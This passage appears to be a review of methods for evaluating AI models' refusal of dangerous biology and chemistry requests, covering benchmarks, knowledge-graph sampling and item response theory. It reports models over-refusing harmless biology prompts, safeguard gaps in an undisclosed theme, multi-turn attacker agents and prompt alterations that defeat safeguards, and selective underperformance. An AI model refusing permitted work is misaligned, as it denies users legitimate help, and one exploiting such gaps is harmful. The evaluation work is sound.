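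Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote all the prompts by hand, and the team accepted a prompt only when reviewers had agreed on it after three rounds. The team then checked whether the accepted prompts covered every theme and every kind of organism or toxin. It also used AI models to score features such as detail, practicality and the apparent skill of the person asking, to check that the prompts varied enough. Where coverage or variety was thin, experts wrote more prompts and reviewers checked them in the same way. This guards well against experts writing a great deal about their own specialism and little about neighbouring ones, but it cannot uncover a theme that is missing from the team's own list.

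Between April and June 2026, Marshall and colleagues sent every prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. A request blocked by a developer's filter counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller AI models voted on whether the reply contained the substance of what the prompt had asked for. A real answer surrounded by warnings counted as an answer, and vague or merely related information counted as a refusal. The paper calls its scores "compliance", by which it means correctly refusing a dangerous prompt or answering a harmless one. The term can mislead readers because researchers often use it for a model that does what the user asks.

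Refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. No model with downloadable weights refused even half of them. Only ten of the 398 prompts were refused by all 52 models in at least seven of the ten runs.

Models did better on harmless prompts, and most answered more than 98% of them. The exceptions were mostly the cautious models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused more of the dangerous prompts than any other model, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes such mistakes to models misjudging prompts that are close to dangerous material. That explanation fits most of them, including the 23 of 60 such prompts (38%) that Sonnet 4.6 wrongly refused. It does not explain why Sonnet 4.6 also refused 10 of the 84 prompts on ordinary biology (12%).

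BioTIER uses single messages without jailbreaks, and its graders did not check whether answers were correct or useful. A low refusal rate therefore shows how much a model is willing to discuss, but not how much its answers would help an attacker.

### One failing theme behind a good average

Four Anthropic models refused about 94–96% of the dangerous prompts, the best results in the test. All four did badly on the same 12-prompt theme, whose name Marshall and colleagues withhold for safety. In the table, a prompt counts as answered if the model refused it in six or fewer of the ten runs.

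| Model | Refusal rate, all 398 prompts | Answered in the failing theme (of 12) | Answered elsewhere (of 386) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 9 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 10 | 14 |

This theme holds 3% of the dangerous prompts but accounts for 42–45% of the four models' failures. Opus 4.8 answered 83% of the prompts inside the theme and 3% of those outside it. Someone who reads only that a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests would miss this concentration, and would probably imagine that the model fails at random, about once in twenty requests.

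The problem would have been hard to see in the average. A model that answered all 12 prompts in the theme and refused every other prompt would score 97%, better than any of the 52 models. Giving all 29 themes equal weight does not help either. Opus 4.8 averages 94.5% across themes, the same as the share of prompts it refused under the table's rule. Readers can see the gap only if the evaluator also publishes the result for that theme.

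Even then, the results depend on which themes the authors listed and how they divided them. If they had merged the failing theme with a 24-prompt theme that Opus 4.8 always refused, the model would have answered 10 of the 36 prompts, or 28%, which looks much less alarming. If they had never thought of the failing theme, the model's refusal rate under the table's rule would have risen from 94.5% to 96.9%, and the results would have given no sign that a theme was missing.

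The weakness extends beyond Anthropic's models. Of the 52 models, 36 answered all 12 prompts, and none answered fewer than six. Developers may have overlooked the theme, or many of them may have considered it and decided that the material was safe to discuss. The results would look much the same either way, and Marshall and colleagues accept that experts' classifications involve subjective judgement about where risk begins. Sonnet 4.6 refused half of the prompts, so at least one developer's safeguards block some of this material. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing what the theme is, and 12 prompts is a small sample.

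### The same models a few weeks later

A test result can also go out of date. On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues reran the test on four leading models with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Refusal rate in May | Refusal rate on 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

Three of the four scores changed by 12 to 28 percentage points in about seven weeks. Opus 4.8's score was steady, but that is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because its first run was on 28 May, only five weeks before its second.

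Gemini's improvement coincided with a change outside the model. In May none of its refusals came from the API, the interface through which other software reaches the model, but in July almost all of them did. Google appears to have added a filter, with little effect on responses to harmless prompts, where all four models' scores stayed within about two points. The shifts were spread across many themes, which suggests general changes to safeguards rather than a fix for a single gap. SecureBio concludes that developers keep modifying their safeguards after release.

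A refusal rate therefore describes a model together with its filters on a particular day. Nobody could have predicted how GPT-5.5 would behave in July from a test run in May, even one that covered dangerous biology perfectly. Capability results remain valid for longer, because a model's knowledge does not change until the developer trains it again.

### Taxonomies taken from regulations

Evaluators can start from governments' published control lists instead of asking experts what is dangerous. Critics then cannot easily accuse them of choosing convenient topics, and anyone can compare the test with the lists.

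Jiang and colleagues built SOSBENCH from terms officially classed as hazardous in chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. They collected the terms from documents by the US government, the United Nations and other bodies, then added technical synonyms from scientific databases to make the test demand more expertise. They inserted the terms into templates for harmful requests, and an AI model generated variations. The test has 3,000 prompts, 500 for each field. Of the 26 models tested, DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful responses to 84.9% of the prompts and GPT-4.1 to 50.3%.

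Those rates apply to selected prompts. Jiang and colleagues first tried the candidates on three small models with weak safeguards. If none of the three gave a harmful answer to any of several prompts about a term, they dropped those prompts, reasoning that stronger models would refuse them or lack the knowledge to answer. This selection helps the test expose failures efficiently, but it probably raises the harmful rate above what a random draw from the regulated terms would give. The project also uses "coverage" in an unusual sense, counting a term as fully covered once some prompt about it has drawn a harmful answer from all three small models.

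*SciHazard*, which Li and colleagues published in July 2026, extends the approach to 12 disciplines, including law and economics. For seven of them, the team compiled a list of 1,548 controlled substances from regulations. For each substance, AI models proposed three technical obstacles to misusing it, and the team combined these with four stages, from obtaining the substance to using it. For the other five disciplines, which have no such substances, AI models looked for harmful scenarios in sources such as reports of cyberattacks and financial crises. The resulting test has 2,400 hazardous questions and 600 harmless ones.

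Li and colleagues say that these combinations ensure systematic coverage of the whole course of misuse. But 1,548 substances, three obstacles and four stages give 18,576 combinations. Even if all 2,400 hazardous questions were about substances and each covered a different combination, they would cover only 13% of the total. Only the substances come from the regulations. AI models supplied the obstacles and helped write the questions, so the test may be missing whatever those models tend to omit.

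*SciHazard* does reveal one kind of imbalance, because it grades every question on five levels of severity. Li and colleagues applied the same scale to older tests and found that SOSBENCH leaned towards the lower levels, while another benchmark had 76% of its questions at the highest. A benchmark can therefore have the same number of questions in every field, as SOSBENCH does, and still cover the levels of possible harm very unevenly.

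The deeper limitation is that governments mainly control things an inspector can find and seize, such as organisms and chemicals, while much dangerous knowledge concerns methods. BioTIER gives an idea of how much a list of such things would miss. SecureBio's experts marked every prompt that involved an organism or toxin on the control lists of the US or the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls. Only 174 of the 398 dangerous prompts did. In the set the experts considered most dangerous, 82 of 249 did, so two-thirds involved nothing on those lists.

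### Listing what people already fear

A critic could object that every taxonomy described here lists only the risks its authors already feared. A model that is dangerous in a way none of them imagined will pass. A review of 210 safety benchmarks found that 81% had this limitation, testing only risks defined in advance.

Ackerman and colleagues concede much of this. As far as they know, nobody on their team or among their experts has planned a biological attack, so they had to reason from past cases and general principles. A real attacker may be more motivated to find an unusual route. They tried to compensate by recruiting people who had assessed real threats for governments, and they recommend combining benchmarks with red teaming, in which people play the attacker and improvise.

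They reply that other experts can at least criticise an explicit scheme, which the team can then revise. Critics have nothing to compare a test with when its authors take whatever questions are easy to get and never state what they meant to include. Taking whatever is easy to get is called convenience sampling, and Bean and colleagues found it in 27% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

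Comparing explicit lists can show what each one omits. The Biothreat Benchmark lacks the viruses and toxins that BioTIER includes, because it has so far covered only bacteria. BioTIER has no theme for the decision to seek a biological weapon, which is a whole category in the Biothreat Benchmark. A list can also guide later work. Marshall and colleagues plan to expand themes where models fail into separate, larger tests.

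The reply is weaker against dangers that no one in the field has thought of. Biosecurity is a small profession, and SecureBio developed its categories with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and other organisations in the same field. When two taxonomies agree, their authors may have learned from the same people and the same few historical cases. Marshall and colleagues themselves warn that if all developers adopt one standard, they may all have the same blind spots.

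Secrecy further limits who can critique the taxonomies. Ackerman and colleagues restrict the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because an attacker could use it as a blueprint, and they withhold the details of four of the nine categories from the public version. SecureBio publishes its themes but gives the full set of prompts only to developers and researchers whose requests it approves. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that only people the authors have vetted can look for missing tasks, and many of those people will have had much the same training as the authors.

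## What does sampling from a knowledge graph add?

Experts who write a taxonomy can include only what they think of. An evaluator can instead build the sampling frame from existing texts and databases, which contain many facts that experts would miss. A knowledge graph stores these facts in a uniform format, so a program can count them, draw some at random and turn each one into a question.

### Things, relations and links

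A knowledge graph consists of things, such as a tyre lever or an inner tube, and named relations between them. Two things and the relation that joins them make a link, and each link states one fact. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, write the graph as $G = \langle E, R, F \rangle$, where $E$ is the set of things, $R$ the set of relations and $F$ the set of facts. Each fact is a triple $(e_1, r, e_2)$, meaning that $e_1$ has the relation $r$ to $e_2$. A fragment of a graph about bicycle repair might look like this (the cassette is the cluster of toothed rings on the back wheel):

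| First thing | Relation | Second thing | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre lever | removes | Tyre | What does a tyre lever remove? |
| Patch | repairs | Inner tube | What does a patch repair? |
| Chain | drives | Cassette | What does the chain drive? |
| Chain whip | helps remove | Cassette | What does a chain whip help remove? |

The program makes each question by hiding one end of a link. It can also join two links, as in "Which tool helps remove the part that the chain drives?"

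Hiding one end of a link can leave more than one right answer. *KGLens* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Barack Obama, who studied at both Columbia University and Harvard Law School. A name can also be ambiguous, since there is a Waterloo in Ontario and another in Iowa. The program therefore gives the AI model that writes the questions each thing's alternative names. It asks open questions only about things with fewer than ten outgoing links, and yes-or-no questions about the rest. When the answer is "no", it picks a false answer of a plausible kind, such as a university that Obama did not attend.

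### Checking what a model has forgotten

Jiang, Zhai and colleagues use single links as the unit in LUCID, a program that audits unlearning. They applied it to MUSE, an unlearning benchmark based on news articles and books. Each collection contains some text that the model should forget and some that it should keep. MUSE uses 100 questions to check whether the model has forgotten the text it should forget.

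LUCID first extracts links from the text to be forgotten and the text to be kept. It then deletes every link from the first that also appears in the second, because the model is supposed to retain those facts. Finally, a language model writes roughly four questions for each remaining link, using the link and the passage it came from.

| | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Links in the text to forget | 24,763 | 41,123 |
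| Links left after removing shared facts | 16,912 | 27,254 |
| Remaining links that MUSE's questions match | 102 (0.6%) | 473 (1.7%) |
| Questions LUCID generated | 69,609 | 111,855 |

MUSE's questions matched 2,922 links in Books before LUCID removed the shared facts, and 84% of those links were facts the model was supposed to keep. Even the 1.7% figure overstates MUSE's coverage, because it counts a link as covered when the things at both ends match those in the questions, even if no question asks about the relation between them. If each question tests one fact, 100 questions can cover at most 0.4% of the remaining links in Books.

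LUCID's questions drew many more remembered answers than MUSE's, mostly because there were more of them. On News, before any unlearning, the model gave 4,688 answers containing all the words of the reference answer, compared with 33 on MUSE. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues call this a 142-fold increase in detection power, but LUCID also has about 700 times as many questions. By this criterion, the model remembered the answers to 6.7% of LUCID's questions and 33% of MUSE's. Under a looser criterion that accepts answers with the same meaning, the shares were 34% on LUCID and 19% on MUSE.

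The extra questions were more useful for one of the unlearning methods tried on Books. After this method, MUSE found no word-for-word memories, while LUCID found 1,435, or 1.3% of its questions. A random sample of 100 LUCID questions would have about a 27% chance of missing all of them. By LUCID's looser criterion, the best of four methods on News reduced the number of remembered answers by only 9%.

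Removing the shared facts also changed the results. After one method on News, 14.4% of the model's answers counted as word-for-word memories with the shared facts included, and 7.0% without them. Deleting shared facts makes sense in an audit of forgetting, but a safety evaluator should be careful about doing the same. In the bicycle example, it would delete tyre removal, which every beginner's manual explains. That is reasonable if the evaluator wants to measure uplift over the manuals, but a mistake if they want to know whether the model can guide someone through the whole repair.

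### Measuring breadth and depth

A graph can also show whether a model knows a little about many things or a lot about a few. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, drew random entries from Wikidata, a public database of about 118 million. They asked the model for a short overview of each that included three randomly chosen facts, such as an actor's occupation, place of birth and children. If the overview did not match the entry's description, they counted a breadth error. If it matched but a requested fact was wrong or missing, they counted a depth error.

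They tested 25 models, each on ten sets of 150 questions. Breadth errors fell from about 55% of attempted answers among the smallest models to about 12% among large commercial ones. Depth errors fell less, from about 52% to 27% of the facts checked. Large models usually recognised the subject but often got details wrong. A dangerous procedure may depend on details, so an evaluator who asked only for overviews would overestimate what the model could help someone do.

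The questions were an uneven sample of Wikidata. The program favoured rarer types of thing and ignored relations that the researchers considered trivial, such as a person's given name. It also skipped anything with fewer than three usable facts, which excluded poorly documented subjects. Robertson and colleagues add that Wikidata itself is uneven across topics, cultures and languages.

### Searching for weak spots

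KGLens, the older program, looks for gaps in a model's knowledge. For each link $j$, it keeps a probability distribution for the model's error rate, $\theta_j \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_j, \beta_j)$. Both parameters start at 1, which makes every error rate equally likely. A wrong answer adds 1 to $\alpha_j$, a right answer adds 1 to $\beta_j$, and each result also updates neighbouring links. In each round, the program draws a random error rate from every link's distribution and tests the 64 links with the highest draws. Most questions therefore test links where it suspects a high error rate, but links with uncertain error rates can still be selected.

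The method finds gaps efficiently. In a simulation with a graph about basketball, it estimated the hardest links as accurately as four and a half complete passes through the graph, with 65% of the computing. But its scores do not estimate how much of the whole graph a model knows. Zheng and colleagues ran 60 rounds, or 3,840 tests, on graphs of up to 8,704 links, and reported the share of tested links that each model usually got right. That share is probably too low for the whole graph, because the program favours links that the model is likely to get wrong.

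Suppose a knowledge graph about bicycles has 1,000 links and a model knows 900 of them. An adaptive search tests 200 links, including 80 of the 100 the model doesn't know. The model gets 120 of the 200 right, or 60%, although it knows 90% of the graph. In a capability test for dangerous knowledge, where ignorance counts as a pass, this search would raise the pass rate from 10% to 40% and make the model look safer than it is.

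A safety evaluator would therefore want to reverse the search and look for links that the model probably knows. That would be a good way to find dangerous knowledge, but it would bias the average in the other direction. The simplest solution is to estimate the average from a separate random sample. An evaluator who knows each link's chance of selection can instead correct the bias by giving more weight to results from links that were unlikely to be chosen.

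### Random draws with a confidence interval

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for drawing random questions from a graph and calculating a confidence interval for the model's success rate. Its medical example uses PrimeKG, a graph with about four million links. The program draws a drug, then a disease that the drug treats, then a disease that makes the drug unsafe to take. The model is then asked which drug treats the first disease and is unsafe with the second. After many draws, the program uses the number of correct answers to compute a range for the probability that the model correctly answers a question drawn this way. The draws must be independent, so neither the model nor the grader may retain information from one question to the next.

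The *Lumos* paper gives no medical results of its own. It takes the test from *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024), which includes the relevant text in the prompt, along with distracting passages. The test therefore measures how well a model reads more than what it already knows, and the title of the version published in 2026, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, describes it better. To test stored knowledge, an evaluator could use the same draws and leave out the text.

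A program can sample links at random in several ways. It may draw links directly, or it may draw an entity first and then one of its links, as *Lumos* does with drugs. If there are $N$ starting entities, the second method gives each link of an entity with $d$ links a probability of $1/(Nd)$, so each link from a well-connected entity is less likely to be drawn than one from an entity with few links.

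Suppose a bicycle graph has ten tools and 100 links. The Allen key, which fits bolts all over a bicycle, has 82 of the links, and the other nine tools have two each. A model knows everything about Allen keys and nothing about the other tools. If the evaluator draws links directly, the model will answer about 82% of the questions correctly. If she draws a tool first and then one of its links, it will answer about 10% correctly. If not knowing the answer counts as a pass, the pass rate is 18% when she draws links directly and 90% when she draws tools first. Both samples are random and have sound confidence intervals, but they describe different sets of questions. *Lumos* lets users set the sampling weights, so they can at least state which set they mean.

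A confidence interval for a model's accuracy on one set of questions may reveal little about its accuracy on another, as results from simulated driving show. Chaudhary and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL, a model that interprets images, 200 scenes in clear weather and asked whether a right turn was possible. A right turn was possible in every scene. The 95% interval for the model's accuracy was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. An evaluator who sampled only clear scenes would have had a valid interval for those conditions but would not have known that the model did much worse in rain.

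### Conversations drawn from a graph

The same statistics work for refusal tests. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, developed C3LLM, which estimates how often a conversation leads to a catastrophic reply. They took 68 harmful goals from an existing benchmark, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime. For each goal, AI models wrote related but less harmful questions, and the researchers kept 100. The graph links two questions if their meanings are similar but not nearly identical.

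Under the simplest rule for making a conversation, the program picks the last question at random from the 100. It then works backwards, each time choosing at random among the linked questions it has not yet used. Another AI model judges whether any reply reveals the information requested in the harmful goal. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations per goal for each rule and calculated a 95% interval for the chance of a catastrophic reply. The table gives the median lower and upper bounds across the goals in each field.

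| Model | Chemistry and biology | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 12.3–37.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.2–29.1% | 22.9–50.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.6–35.9% | 26.4–54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.1–49.8% | 47.2–75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 31.8–60.7% | 40.3–69.1% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. They do show that a model's risk can vary a lot by subject, since Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse in cybercrime than in chemistry and biology. The results also depend on the rule for drawing questions. When the last question had to be close to the harmful goal, Claude Sonnet 4's interval in cybercrime rose from 12.3–37.1% to 19.5–46.7%. The paper's headline result, a lower bound above 70% for DeepSeek-R1, comes from another rule, which also alters the prompts to defeat safeguards.

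The intervals are wide because 50 conversations is a small sample. Even when a model gave no catastrophic reply in any of them, the upper bound was 7.1%. The 95% guarantee applies to each goal separately, not to the medians in the table. A model with a low median could still fail often on a few goals, as BioTIER's best models did on one theme.

Sampling lets the researchers draw conclusions about far more conversations than they ran. With 100 questions, there are more than nine billion possible sequences of five different questions, and 50 random draws are enough to estimate the failure rate across all of them. But the confidence interval covers only conversations built from those 100 questions, so it doesn't apply when a real user asks something else. It also depends on the judging model, because a dangerous reply that the judge misses counts as safe.

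### Covering a graph and covering a domain

LUCID generates questions for every link that remains in its graph, so it covers practically all of that graph. It may still miss facts in the original text, and other knowledge about the subject that the text doesn't include. The guarantees from *Lumos* and C3LLM likewise apply to a particular graph and a particular sampling rule. To conclude anything about the domain, an evaluator needs separate evidence that the graph represents it well.

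Some of that evidence can come from checking the graph against its source. *MEDAKA* (2025) describes a medical graph that language models extracted from drug leaflets. In a sample of 100 leaflets, 96.6% of the links were correct. But when the researchers read ten leaflets in full, they found that the graph had missed 79 of 619 relations, or 12.8%. If a hazard graph missed the same share and a model passed the evaluation on 95% of its links, the pass rate for all the facts in the source could be anywhere from 83% to 96%. That range doesn't cover facts missing from the source itself.

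A model may have learned facts that are missing from the graph. *CLR-Fact* (2024) points out that no graph can hold everything in a model's training data, which includes books, papers and web pages. Missing links can also cause grading errors. If the graph lists one tool for a job and the model gives another that works equally well, a simple grader will mark the answer wrong. A capability test will then underestimate the model.

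Wrong links usually also make a model appear ignorant, because its true answer fails to match the false one in the graph. *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026) reports human-checked accuracy of 91% for a dataset of sports facts from the graph NELL and 85% for a more varied one from DBpedia. LUCID's graphs were worse. In a manual check, only 76% of the extracted facts in News and 61% in Books accurately represented the text. Even so, 91% of the answers in News and 84% in Books were consistent with their sources, probably in part because the question writer also saw the original passage.

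Wrong links take fairly little time to measure, unlike missing knowledge. Marchesin and colleagues assume that a person needs about 45 seconds to identify a thing and 25 seconds to check a fact about it. At that rate, checking three facts about each of 67 things takes a little over two hours. For a graph that is 85% accurate, this gives a margin of error of roughly five percentage points, or somewhat more if errors about the same thing tend to cluster. Language models are a poor substitute for human checkers. DeepSeek-V3, for example, judged only 47% of the DBpedia facts to be correct. Marchesin and colleagues therefore use the models' judgements only to sort the graph into strata, and have people check a random sample from each. This reduced the checking time by between 11% and 54%.

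Even a complete and accurate graph would give a misleading result if trivial facts counted as much as serious ones. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 bicycle links give the names and dates of old parts, and the other ten explain how to make a wreck rideable. A model that knows only those ten would have a pass rate of 99%. If the evaluator gave each important link 50 times the weight of an ordinary one, the pass rate would fall to 66%. But the graph doesn't show which links are important or whether 50 is the right weight. KGLens faced a similar problem, though it judged links by interest rather than danger. It set aside more than half of the links in its graph about countries because they did not seem worth asking about. Sampling from a graph therefore still depends on the kind of expert judgement that goes into a taxonomy.

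Many procedures cannot be recorded as a single link. "A patch repairs an inner tube" is one link, but a successful repair also depends on roughening the rubber, waiting for the glue to dry and pressing hard enough, in that order. A graph can record the order of steps, and a program can generate questions that follow several links in a row. But these questions cannot replace a test of the whole task, and for procedures, a graph of tasks and their dependencies may be more useful than a graph of facts.

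## Is it better to map capabilities than facts?

A graph of tasks and their dependencies is a simple capability ontology, which is a structured description of abilities and how they depend on one another. Where a topic list for bicycle repair might have an entry for "wheels", an ontology would have one for straightening a bent wheel, with levels such as spotting the fault, fixing it with a manual, and fixing an unfamiliar wheel without a manual. Its links would show that straightening a wheel requires judging spoke tension, and which ways of repairing a wrecked bicycle require a straight wheel.

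AI developers already use levels of this kind in their safety policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes two levels of hacking ability from OpenAI's policy. A model at the "High" level removes bottlenecks that now limit large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model can reach "Critical" by devising and carrying out new strategies against hardened targets, given only a broad goal. A list of topics could not distinguish these levels, because both concern the same subject.

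Experts still have to write the entries, and they can misjudge what is difficult. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, gives success rates on challenges graded by difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of attempts at Easy challenges, 15% at Medium and 17% at Hard. The newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. Both models did better on Hard than on Medium, which suggests that the labels are at best a rough guide. An evaluator can instead estimate difficulty from the results.

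### Measuring difficulty and ability

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers from a single table of results. For AI models, the table has a row for each model and a column for each question, with a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one. The method assumes that a model's chance of answering correctly depends on its ability, $\theta$, and on two properties of the question. The difficulty, $b$, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of being right. The discrimination, $a$, is how sharply that chance rises around $b$. The probability of a correct answer is

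$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Plotted against ability, this gives an S-shaped curve. The table compares two invented questions about bicycles, both with a difficulty of zero.

| Question | Ability −1 | Ability 0 | Ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt question ($a=1$) | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Sharp question ($a=3$) | 5% | 50% | 95% |

A program searches for the values of each model's ability and each question's difficulty and discrimination that together best fit all the results. Because the ability estimates account for question difficulty, evaluators can compare two models that answered different questions.

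The curve also determines how much an evaluator learns from each question. Statisticians call this information and calculate it as $I = a^2P(1-P)$, which is greatest when the model has an even chance of being right. For a model of ability zero, the sharp question provides 2.25 units and the blunt one 0.25, so ten sharp questions provide as much information as 90 blunt ones. If the model had a 98% chance of answering the blunt question correctly, that question would provide only about 0.02 units. An adaptive test therefore updates its estimate of the model's ability after every answer and picks the question that provides the most information at that level.

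Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the method to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. They counted safe replies as correct, so "ability" in their study mostly means a tendency to respond safely. They estimated the questions' properties from three-quarters of the models, used the rest to check how well a short test predicted the full score, and repeated this for 20 random splits. For several benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough, which reduced the testing needed by 97–99%.

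Those ten questions predict the score on the full benchmark, but they provide no evidence about anything the benchmark omits. The method also favours questions that help rank models, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped every question on which all the models got the same result. But a dangerous question that every model answers may be the most important finding in a safety test. Most models answered every prompt in BioTIER's failing theme, for example, and a short test built to rank models could easily leave such prompts out.

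### When questions measure different abilities

A single ability score makes sense only if all the questions measure the same ability. Suppose one model knows everything about tyres and nothing about gears, and another knows the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of tyre and gear questions, both score 50%. On a short test that happens to contain eight tyre questions and two gear questions, the first model scores 80% and the second 20%.

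Pooled safety benchmarks do not meet this condition. In the data that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected, one underlying factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three together explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the answers were graded |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | By a language model |
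| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | By a trained scoring program |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | By matching fixed text |

By contrast, strict models do worse on OR-Bench-Hard because they also refuse more of its requests, which are harmless but look harmful. Ai2, an AI research institute, describes a similar mixture within one benchmark, WildJailbreak. Results on its harmful prompts are more closely associated with safety, and results on its harmless prompts with general reasoning, so averaging them can hide the difference.

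AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer also consist of requests that a model should refuse, yet neither falls into the refusal group. One possible explanation is that the three factors partly reflect differences between graders, since they correspond to three broad ways of grading, shown in the right-hand column.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* gives wider evidence for this suspicion. The researchers compared how 48 benchmarks ranked 53 models, after excluding eight others for saturation or formatting problems. Two tests labelled "refusal" should rank the models similarly if they measure the same thing. But for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between tests with the same label varied widely and were often near or below zero. Capability tests had the opposite problem, because reasoning tests often correlated as strongly with knowledge tests as with one another.

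The researchers also found that, among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label. When they grouped formats only by whether a language model graded the answers, a shared label no longer predicted higher agreement.

A test's label can mislead. One of the bias tests includes a question that describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may name the man out of prejudice or because it reasons badly, and the test's rankings were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

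A test can be good even if its parts agree only weakly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* cites the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health that need not be correlated. Dangerous biology may similarly require several unrelated abilities. An evaluator can still measure and report all of them, but cannot use a few questions about one to judge the others.

Item response theory also assumes that, among models of equal ability, success on one question does not make success on another more likely. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption can be more problematic for some AI benchmarks. If ten questions all depend on the same fact, they provide little more information than one question would, but the formula counts them as ten, so the margin of error comes out too small.

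The curves also come from existing models, which are few compared with the thousands of people who take a school test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench questions that discriminated best in one half. In the other half, these questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. A statistical correction for small samples raised the figure to 68%.

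A new model with unusual training may not fit the curves at all, but a poor fit can be a useful warning. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones may be behaving differently on purpose. When the researchers told models to be especially cautious on only some of the questions, a check for such patterns caught at least 80% of cases, with the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models by mistake.

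### Which biology tasks still distinguish models

In August 2026, Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND examined what benchmark data can show about new AI capabilities in dual-use biology, meaning biology with both beneficial and harmful applications. For *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, they applied item response theory to the tests and combined the statistical estimates with a taxonomy for interpreting the tasks. Many tasks were uninformative, but a "discriminating frontier" of tasks still separates models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

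An average score can make gains of this kind look small. Suppose a test has 400 questions about bicycles, and every recent model answers the 300 easiest correctly. Last year's best model also answered 20 of the 100 hard ones, and this year's answers 60. The overall score rises only from 80% to 90%, although the number of hard questions answered has tripled. If the dangerous knowledge is mostly in the hard questions, an evaluator needs to report the score on those questions separately.

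The statistics can identify which tasks in a biology benchmark are hard, but experts need other evidence to argue that those tasks matter for harm.

The useful questions also change as leading models approach the maximum score on one benchmark after another. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which analyses 39 models and 14 benchmarks, points out that this makes results hard to compare across years. Item response theory can put an old test and a new one on the same scale if they share some questions or if some models have taken both.

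### Why knowledge, defence and harm do not add up

Even a perfect measure of biological ability would not show whether a model shares what it knows. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures knowledge, defence and harm separately. Knowledge is the model's ability on multiple-choice questions, estimated with item response theory. Defence is how well the model resists an AI agent that tries to get dangerous material from it over several turns. Harm consists of two numbers: how often the model withholds harmful content, and how usable the content is when the model provides it.

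They applied these measures to 12 commercial models in chemistry and biology, from four families and spanning 41 months of releases. Knowledge rose within every family, while changes in defence differed between families. When models complied, the severity of the content they produced stayed within a band of 8.6 points and did not fall over time. Models with strong defences did not give less usable answers when they complied.

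The correlations between knowledge, defence and severity ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that the measures are distinct, but 12 models are too few to show how distinct they are. By a rough calculation, an observed correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.86.

They argue that the scores should be kept separate, partly because they have different units. Knowledge is a position on an ability scale, defence and severity are marks from a grading scheme, and the frequency of withholding is a proportion, so their sum would be meaningless. They also argue that no score can substitute for another. A knowledge score alone overstates the risk from a model that has a lot of knowledge but refuses to share it, while a defence score alone understates the risk from one that refuses nearly everything but gives detailed help on the rest.

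Quantities in different units can still be combined. An evaluator who knows how harm comes about can multiply them, and Jin and colleagues calculate an expected harm for each model. But a single figure can hide an important difference. Suppose one model complies with 2% of dangerous requests and gives detailed answers with a severity of 90 out of 100, while another complies with 30% and gives vague answers with a severity of 6. Both have an expected harm of 1.8 per request. If each attempt were independent, someone who asked each model 50 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one detailed answer from the first, but would get only vague answers from the second.

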